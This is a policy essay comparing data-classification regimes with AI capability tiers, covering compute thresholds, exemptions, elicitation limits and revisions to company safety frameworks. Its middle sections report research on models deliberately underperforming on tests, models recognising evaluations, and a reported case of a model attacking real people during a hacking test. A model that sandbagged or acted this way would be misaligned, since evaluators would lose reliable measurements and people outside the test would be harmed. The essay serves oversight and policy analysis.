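Developers distil models mainly because small ones are cheaper to run, so a capable student below the threshold isn't evidence that its developer was trying to avoid it. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a possible loophole but don't identify a developer that used it. They suggest that regulators allow for distillation reducing the training compute a model needs by up to about a factor of ten. Multiplying the student's total by ten would give 4 × 10²⁵ and put the model in the upper tier. The Commission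 can already designate a model below the threshold, but it first has to notice how capable the model is.

In data law, the closest counterpart to training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is inferring an illness from shopping receipts. US secrecy rules are stricter about copying, since a classified label carries over to new documents that copy the classified material. An equivalent rule for AI would give a student its teacher's tier until tests justified a lower one. But it could also put a small French-tutoring model in the top tier because a frontier model wrote the exercises it was trained on.

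### Developers that choose their own class

As adopted in 2024, Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts a system from the high-risk class, even if its purpose is on the Act's list, when it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do one of four limited jobs:

- carry out a narrow procedural task;
- improve work that a person has already finished;
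- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's judgement;
- prepare material for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that converts CVs to a standard layout would probably be exempt, but software that scores applicants would not. A program that highlights CVs lacking a required qualification is harder to classify. Its developer could argue that it only prepares CVs for the recruiter, who makes the decision, but a busy recruiter might reject every highlighted applicant without reading further.

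The developer decides whether the exemption applies before selling the system. It must document its reasons and register the system, but it doesn't need an authority's approval. Authorities can reclassify the system later, and can fine a developer that misclassified it to escape the rules. There seems to be no published count of how many developers have used or misused the exemption. The closest precedent in data security is the false security scores that defence contractors reported to the Pentagon.

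### When someone else changes the model

A company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model can become its legal "provider", with a developer's duties for the changes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

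The hypothetical model Osprey was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a third of which is about 6.7 × 10²⁵. Another company could modify it using 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and still fall below the indicative line. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

A second gap appears near the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. Training the finished model took 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations in total, which is over the systemic-risk threshold. But the addition is only 31% of the original, so the second company would not normally become the provider, and the first company's model remains below the threshold. If the first company had done all the training, or had hired the second to do it, the work would count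 as one model and the duties would apply.

Under the Commission's broad definition, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and everything its developer later does to it belongs to the same model. A developer therefore can't restart the count by giving each round of fine-tuning a new name. A distilled student with its own pre-training run seems to be a separate model, although the guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make the boundary hard to draw.

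Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower line, 15%, for a related question, which is when fine-tuning should count towards a compute threshold. They assume that a model's prediction error falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.15), where *C* is compute. They take a 2% fall in error as the smallest improvement that researchers could reliably detect. This requires multiplying compute by

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

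or about 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

A dangerous change could fall below either fraction. Maiwald and colleagues needed less than 0.5% of the original compute to restore a protein model's missing ability to work with viruses. Anonymized health records have the same weakness, since one cheap outside source can be enough to re-identify the patients. A rule based on the size of a modification would also need to cover hazardous changes of any size, such as training on restricted virus data or removing a model's refusals.

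### Models that never leave the company

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply only if a developer places the model on the EU market. Selling access or publishing the weights counts. Under the guidelines, internal use also counts if it is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. The Act's definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

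A bank that builds a general-purpose model and uses it to decide on loans can't avoid its duties by keeping the model on its own computers. But a laboratory that uses an unreleased model only to design its next one might have no duties for the unreleased model, even though Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers that use and a model can be stolen or act harmfully before anyone sells it. If the model also writes code for the laboratory's public chatbot, lawyers could argue about whether that work is "essential".

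HIPAA has a similar gap for health records held by companies it doesn't cover. Attaching some duties, such as protecting the weights, to training or internal use would close the gap for AI. OpenAI's framework already does this for models it rates Critical, though only as company policy.

### Tests that find too little

A test can fail to draw out a model's full ability because of a poor prompt, missing tools or too little computing time. Evaluators call this weak elicitation. Pistillo and Villalobos report that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to answer questions usually makes up for using about 100 times less in training. An evaluator with a small budget can therefore find much less ability than a well-funded attacker would find in the same model.

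The number of attempts matters too. If a model breaks into a test network on 10% of its tries, an evaluator who allows one try will usually record a failure. An attacker who can make 20 independent tries has a

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

chance of at least one success. Hackers often can try again, and they know when they have got in. In biology, a failed attempt may cost weeks, so a single-try score can be closer to what a user would achieve.

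Evaluators can't directly measure how much a test has missed, because they would need to know the model's full ability, which is what they were trying to find. They can look for signs that it missed something, such as scores that keep rising as they add time and tools. Data experts face the same problem when they test whether someone could identify patients in a dataset, because the result depends on which outside records they compare it with.

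### Can a model hide what it can do?

When a model deliberately scores below its ability, researchers call it sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a company could then release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, at least when researchers give them a reason. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two experiments. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly if the correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it did. In the other, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and said it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

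The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had found no evidence of models sandbagging spontaneously. That summary dates from January, and models have become much more capable since. Even if models don't sandbag spontaneously, a developer could commit fraud by training one to fail a test.

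*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested whether testers could detect models that hide their abilities. A red team prepared five models, training some to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and others as decoys that kept their abilities. A blue team then tried to identify which models were underperforming, and on which tests, but couldn't reliably tell them from the decoys. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration restored its performance, but similar training sometimes improved the decoys too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been hiding its abilities.

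*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows another method from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. The probability of getting 10 or fewer is about one in 7,000, so a score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when prompted to underperform, the small language models in the study favoured particular positions in the list of options rather than avoiding correct answers. A model that always picks the first option will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread, just like one that knows nothing.

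Data classification has no counterpart here. A hospital record can't make itself look harmless when an expert examines it.

### Models that suspect a test

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not how capable it is. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model acted differently as a result.

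Anthropic examined the model's internal states to try to learn more about how awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. A judge found that this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

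AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested.

A model can also be wrong when it suspects that a situation is simulated. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of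 a problem even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects its capability tier only if it lowers the model's score. Evaluators could compare the model's scores on dangerous tasks with its scores on harmless ones of similar difficulty. If it solved 80% of ordinary protein problems but only 30% of comparable ones about viruses, they would have to find out whether it was refusing, lacked the relevant training data or was deliberately underperforming.

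### Outside testers, fines and safety margins

Outside testers can find abilities that the developer's own testers missed, and they have less reason to stop looking. But outside testing is mostly voluntary. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without AISI's tests. Outside testers also can't examine a model they don't know about, so they can do little about developers that hide a training run or claim a system is exempt.

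Fines address those cases better. A developer that considers only money will comply if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* the fine and *G* the saving from breaking the rule. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Wren's developer, with $200 million in revenue, the maximum is €15 million. If it could save €3 million by not notifying the Commission, even the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of getting caught were above 20%. For French firms that understated their size, *F* was close to zero. Fines can't fix an honest but weak test, because nobody has lied.

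A regulator can use a safety margin without proving that a developer acted in bad faith. To allow for actual compute being 30% higher than estimated, the EU could lower its reporting threshold from 10²⁵ operations to about 7.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁵ / 1.3). For capability tests, suppose a score of 60 marks the higher tier and better tools have raised past scores by up to 15 points. A regulator could then apply the stricter safeguards from 45. Google DeepMind's alert threshold already works somewhat like this. The drawback is that some models scoring between 45 and 60 would get strict safeguards they don't need. The regulator could reduce the margin for a developer that lets outsiders test the model with more time and better tools.

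## How do boundaries change once they are set?

Any boundary eventually goes out of date, because old secrets lose their value to spies and an AI model that was remarkable in 2023 is ordinary now. Governments usually revise data rules through public procedures that take years, and the revisions sometimes fail in court. AI companies can revise their policies in weeks, and Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The main compute thresholds in AI law have not changed.

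### Secrets with an expiry date

Under Executive Order 13526, an official who classifies a document also decides when the classification ends, normally within ten years and rarely beyond 25. Records of lasting historical value lose their classification automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agencies can exempt nine kinds of information, such as the identities of human sources, usually until the record is 50 years old.

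In practice, agencies read the records before the deadline because they fear releasing something harmful. President Clinton created the 25-year rule in 1995 with a deadline of 2000, but he and George W. Bush postponed it until the end of 2006. Congress added a check for nuclear secrets, and a document containing several agencies' secrets must go to each one. By 2009, the National Archives had a backlog of more than 400 million pages, which would take one person about 4,200 years to read at a page a minute for 1,600 hours a year. President Obama told it that year to deal with the backlog by the end of 2013.

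Electronic records make the problem worse. A federal advisory board on declassification reported in 2012 that one intelligence agency was producing about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of classified data every 18 months.

Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document ahead of schedule, and can appeal the agency's decision to a panel drawn from several agencies. The panel has released most of the documents it has decided on, at least in part. These documents aren't a fair sample, because people choose to appeal when they think a document is worth the trouble, but the panel's record suggests that agencies keep secrets longer than a reviewer with less at stake would.

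### A HIPAA rule that lasted six months

In June 2022, the US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) worried that states would use medical records to investigate patients who travelled elsewhere for care. It proposed a change to HIPAA's privacy rule in April 2023 and finalized it a year later.

The new rule barred hospitals and insurers from disclosing records for investigations of people merely for seeking, providing or helping with reproductive care that was lawful where it took place. Police and others who requested such records had to sign a statement that the request was not for a forbidden purpose. The rule restricted a harmful use of data, much as Solove recommends, and left the definition of protected health information almost unchanged.

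Hospitals had to comply from 23 December 2024. Carmen Purl, a Texas doctor, had already sued, arguing that the rule interfered with her duty to report child abuse. On 18 June 2025, Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk struck down most of the rule nationwide. He held that HHS had unlawfully limited state laws on child abuse and public health, and that Congress had not authorised the department to write special rules for politically contested care. The Trump administration did not appeal.

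HHS had followed the full procedure, including publishing a draft and taking comments, but the rule failed because the court found that the department lacked the power to make it. An AI regulator that adds a tier between two existing ones could lose in court for the same reason unless its statute clearly allows this.

### Slow reform of CUI and GDPR

The CUI system has been slow to change since President Obama ordered it in 2010. The detailed rule took six years. Officials began work on a standard contract clause for civilian agencies in 2017 and published a draft in January 2025. NIST finished the third revision of its security requirements for contractors in May 2024, but the Pentagon told its own contractors to keep following the second. That kept the requirements stable for companies, but it also held them to a version that NIST had already replaced.

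In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One change would amend the GDPR to say that information isn't personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else does. Another would add exceptions to Article 9, including one for special category data that remain in an AI system's training data despite efforts to keep them out.

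A leaked draft went further, limiting most special categories to data that directly reveal a trait. This would have reversed much of what the EU's Court of Justice had decided about inferences. The Commission dropped that limit before publishing the proposal.

The Commission says the changes would reduce costs and clarify the law. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data, arguing that it went beyond the court's rulings and would weaken protection. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to any change. By late 2026, the proposals on personal data still did not seem close to adoption, so Article 9's list had not changed since 2018.

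### What the companies changed

The AI companies' changes are easier to follow because all three publish new versions of their policies. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since a company can have several motives.

| Date | Change | Company's reason | Apparent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as a trigger for stricter safeguards | That ability, at the level first chosen, doesn't need them | New analysis |
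| April 2025 | OpenAI replaces four levels with two and removes persuasion | Each level should lead to specific commitments | Models outgrowing the lower levels; competition |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves its ASL-3 security must stop | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little risk | A model nearing the line |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | Its research had identified how models manipulate people | New research |
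| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause and its future safety levels | One company can't keep the whole industry's risk low | Competition; models nearing the line |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds a lower tier of "tracked" levels | Significant harm can begin below its critical levels | New analysis |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for automated AI research | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement | Models nearing the line |

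The October 2024 revision also relaxed Anthropic's testing schedule from every three months to every six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. The revision also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold margin of compute before a model could become dangerous, because nobody could predict the margin reliably. Anthropic admitted that it had recently finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some of them to establish the margin. The changes reflected what the company had learned about testing, but they also removed rules it was struggling to meet.

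The timing of the May 2025 change is harder to defend. Anthropic excluded the insiders on 14 May and applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 eight days later. It argued that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model than by stealing it. That may be right, but the argument would have been more convincing six months earlier. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that a company shouldn't lower a requirement just before it has to meet it.

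### From a promise to pause to an actual pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals.

Two weeks later, the new version of the policy replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer commits to producing the case. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year, so the difficulty in February can't fully explain the change. Anthropic had also published a separate report, as promised, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work.

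Anthropic gave three broader reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act when a model approached one. The US government had turned towards competition and growth. The highest level of security Anthropic had considered was "currently not possible", according to the research organisation RAND, and would need help from national security agencies.

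GovAI worried that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that rivals would use the change as an excuse. But the promise had always had an exception. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI concluded that honesty about the limits was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a line, because crossing it could require expensive safeguards or a pause.

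Anthropic changed the new research threshold again in April and July. In July, it added a requirement that overall progress accelerate, because other factors, such as a shortage of chips, could cancel out AI's contribution.

Anthropic's models may have crossed the new line by 15 July, a week after the July change took effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called this plausible, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the line.

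According to Zinner, Anthropic told US financial regulators on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, though it said that Claude Mythos 5.2, released around the same time, had probably not met it. A forecast can give a company time to prepare, since measurements of progress come after the research that caused it. But the filing didn't say which models Anthropic expected to cause the doubling, or when, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

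Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but argued for slowing down and for laws that limit how fast AI can improve itself. The company paused releases voluntarily, nine months after it stopped promising to pause, and it can choose to resume them.

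### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. By 2025 nearly every new model was at least Medium in some category, so the bottom levels no longer separated models that needed different treatment. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each model again after adding safeguards, and a dangerous model could fall to Medium as a result. OpenAI's new framework leaves the model at High and requires a separate judgment of whether its safeguards are good enough, which keeps hazard and risk apart. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above Medium but would now release High models with safeguards, a contrast that makes the change look larger than it was.

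The competition clause was a larger concession. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the document wasn't much of a commitment and pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

OpenAI filled part of that gap in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical hacking capability. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored everything the model did as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements. OpenAI was therefore writing the rules for the top tier when it already had a model that might belong there.

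OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and said its terms of use and monitoring would cover it. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies had access to much the same published research, so the evidence alone can't explain the difference.

Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, to its framework in February 2025, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies. Most of the company's changes have added hazards or earlier warnings, but the framework also allows it to loosen its limits. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind may change the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense if the original alert was too sensitive,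 but it also lets the company dismiss an alert by deciding that it came too early.

One correction clearly followed evidence. Anthropic found that filters against biological weapons had been off on platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company then raised its published assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but said it had become more likely that similar problems remained undiscovered.

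### Who can move a legal threshold?

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations without a new law. The Act requires it to do so "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change by objecting within three months, which they can extend by another three. The Act sets no fixed date for reviewing the threshold, and the Commission had not changed it by late 2026.

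In California, only the legislature can change the definitions in SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold itself, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York changed which developers its RAISE Act covers before the law took effect. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, legislators amended the law in March 2026 to use California's test of $500 million in revenue instead. The developer of the hypothetical model Osprey, with $200 million in revenue, could have been covered by the original version if it had spent enough on training. The amendment gave companies a single definition for both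 states, but no new evidence had shown that small developers' models were safer.

The EU has changed dates more readily than thresholds. The AI Act's duties for most high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. Civil rights groups objected that people would go without protection in the meantime. The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025.

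### Why a compute line goes stale

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model that took *C* operations to train would, after *t* months, take

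*C* × 2^(−*t*/8)

GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ operations in March 2023. By December 2026, 45 months later, a developer could match it with about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of the EU's threshold. This estimate is uncertain because the number of operations needed could plausibly halve as often as every five months or as slowly as every 14. The figure would be about 2 × 10²² at five months and about 10²⁴ at 14 months.

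A regulator shouldn't simply halve its threshold every eight months, though. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested many of the improvements separately and found that most had small effects. Much of the total gain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the transformer's advantage grows with compute. They concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than earlier estimates implied. A threshold based on the average could therefore fall too fast for the small developers it would newly cover.

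Compute used after training also matters. A model can use more computing power on each answer by reasoning at greater length or making more attempts. In early 2026, AISI tested seven models on simulated attacks against computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no special skill. This compute doesn't count towards the training total, so a model below the threshold can become more dangerous when a customer pays for more compute.

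A fixed threshold also becomes too low as leading developers use more compute, because 10²⁵ then covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. The threshold should rise if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, but fall if the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability. The AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models but justifies its duties by the harm a model could do, so the Commission would have to decide which aim matters more before choosing a new number.

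### Do models ever move down a tier?

OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 resembled moving a model to a lower tier, although GPT-2 had no formal tier. In February, OpenAI withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Two graduate students published a replica in August, and OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The restrictions ended as similar models became available. Since then, no leading company seems to have announced that it moved a particular model to a lower capability level because similar models were available.

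Companies are more willing to relax the safeguards attached to a level than to relax the level itself. Google DeepMind may use weaker security than it recommends for a critical level if public models with similar abilities have weaker protection. It reasons that securing one model does little good when attackers can get similar abilities from another.

Each company can be right that releasing a model without safeguards adds little risk once a competitor has done so, and the combined result can still be bad. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% when no capable model is available and 3% once one company releases such a model without safeguards. A second company's unprotected model might raise the chance only to 3.1%, because attackers already have the first. But if every company had kept its safeguards, the chance would have stayed near 1%.

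US export controls on computers offer a longer record of downgrading. In 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers faster than 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary chips soon approached that speed, and by 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000. Congress required the president to justify each increase in a report and then wait before putting it into effect. The Government Accountability Office found that the 2002 report had not properly analysed how foreign armed forces might use the faster machines. The increases made commercial sense, but the government had come to rely on the computers' wide availability instead of assessing what they could do.

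Once anyone can download an AI model that can help someone build a biological weapon, restricting a second one prevents less harm, but the capability is just as dangerous as before. A regulator could reasonably drop safeguards that no longer achieve anything, such as blocking questions that every free model answers, while keeping the model in its tier. This would preserve useful duties, including reporting incidents and watching for users who seem to be planning an attack.

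### Dates, reasons and the power to revise

A review date has more force if a default outcome takes effect when nobody acts. The 25-year rule opens records by default, so an agency that wants to keep them secret has to justify it. California's yearly recommendation has no such default, and legislators can ignore it. But if a compute threshold expired by default, its duties would no longer apply to dangerous models. A safer default would keep the duties in force and require the regulator to publish a decision by a fixed date on whether to raise, lower or keep the threshold. The declassification backlog is a reason to give the regulator enough staff before setting the date.

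Published reasons make revisions easier to judge. Anthropic's public, dated list of changes shows that the company replaced AI R&D-4 two weeks after calling that threshold hard to rule out. If the National Security Agency raised its classified hacking score just before a favoured company's release, the public would have no similar record. Published reasons also give opponents something to challenge, as HHS discovered, which can help remove a bad rule but also puts good rules at risk.

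The power to revise a boundary matters most when a model is close to it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company can publish a change on the day it takes effect. A better procedure would apply stricter rules at once but delay looser ones, perhaps for three months. The looser rules would not exempt any model already in testing. Claude Opus 4 would then have had to meet the original security standard or wait. A company would sometimes have to keep using a test it knew to be poor for a few months, but it could publish its objections and ask an outside evaluator to approve an exception.

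## Which features of data classification do not carry over to AI?

People who classify a record can usually assume that its contents won't change, that its holder can keep it from others, and that an official can read it before choosing a label. These assumptions are weaker for AI models, because users can make a model more capable by adding tools or training, rival developers can build an equivalent, and testers must infer what a model can do from samples of its work. The same skill can also be used for both attack and defence, a problem that health records share in a milder form. Most of these differences are reasons to change how tiers are run. The spread of dangerous capabilities to open-weight models is more serious, because a tier can end up restricting only capabilities that people can already get elsewhere.

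### The same weights, better results

A model can often do more if it has longer to work, whereas a Secret memo contains the same facts however long someone studies it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than testers normally allow and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
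|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The evidence on hacking is firmer. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar result from Lyptus Research. GPT-5.3 Codex could manage hacking tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours when given two million tokens, and tasks that take 10.5 hours when given ten million.

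Better tools also improve a model's performance. A scaffold is software that surrounds a model and plans its steps, runs other programs or checks its answers. In one comparison in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4 mini gained 31 percentage points in accuracy from scaffolds built by stronger models, and 17 from scaffolds it built itself. The best scaffolds exploited patterns in the benchmark, so some of that gain might not carry over to other work.

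Further training can change a model more deeply. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai did that training itself, with resources that few users have. But GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-funded group could have tried the same kind of training without telling anyone.

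*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do from training that lets it do new ones. If a score rises because the model became more reliable, the original test was too weak, but if the model gained a new ability, the test may have been right at the time. Extra working time raises a similar question. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 sixteen hours per codebreaking task instead of two, and its successes in one part of the benchmark rose from 42 to 47 out of 49. The researchers concluded that the model had gained time to build and run its attacks, not new ability. This distinction matters to scientists, but it makes no difference to the owner of a system the model has broken.

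### Classification by compilation

Data are less fixed than this contrast suggests, because separate items can reveal more when combined. NASA's version of the US secrecy rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), says officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a relationship that no single item reveals and that meets the standard for secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that the US Navy told its classifiers to consider this effect when updating their guides, because the Navy was storing and transmitting so much data.

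Officials have struggled to say when a collection becomes sensitive. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Arvin Quist, a classification specialist, gives a hypothetical example in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but a list of all 500 is classified. Nobody can say whether a list of 23 or a list of 499 should be classified.

Quist, whose argument dates from 1992, would not classify a simple list of unclassified facts, because an adversary could compile the same list. Quist also argues that if releasing each item does zero damage, releasing all of them does zero damage too. That holds only if damage adds up item by item. If *D* is the damage from a disclosure, compilation matters when

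*D*(A and B together) > *D*(A) + *D*(B)

The silos could be such a case, since one location exposes only one silo, but a full list might help an enemy plan to destroy them all at once.

A model combined with tools is similar. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes CRISPR-GPT, a system of cooperating AI agents that junior researchers used to plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. The paper recommends testing the agent and its tools together, not just the model.

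Data classification offers a precedent for regrading combinations, but secrecy officials have an easier job than AI evaluators. A compiled document is a new document that an official can label before it circulates, whereas someone who adds tools to a downloaded model doesn't have to show the result to anybody. Evaluators therefore have to anticipate what users will add, and companies explain poorly how they do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company only 25% for its account of later enhancements, even though that company tries to test models with the tools an attacker might use.

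### How quickly others catch up

An AI capability, unlike an ambassador's cable, can reach outsiders without being leaked or stolen, because another developer can train a model that has it. If that developer publishes the weights, anyone can use the capability without the original company's safeguards.

Four reports estimate how long this takes by finding when a closed model first matched the best open-weight one. Epoch AI published two of them, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). The other two are AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

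| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | 3 months; 6 for the best US model |

These figures don't show which abilities spread fastest. Epoch AI's estimates put open models further behind in hacking than overall, but NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* found that model about four months behind in hacking and six overall. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

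A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that British and American government testers gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 an overall hacking score of 32.2% in July 2026, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

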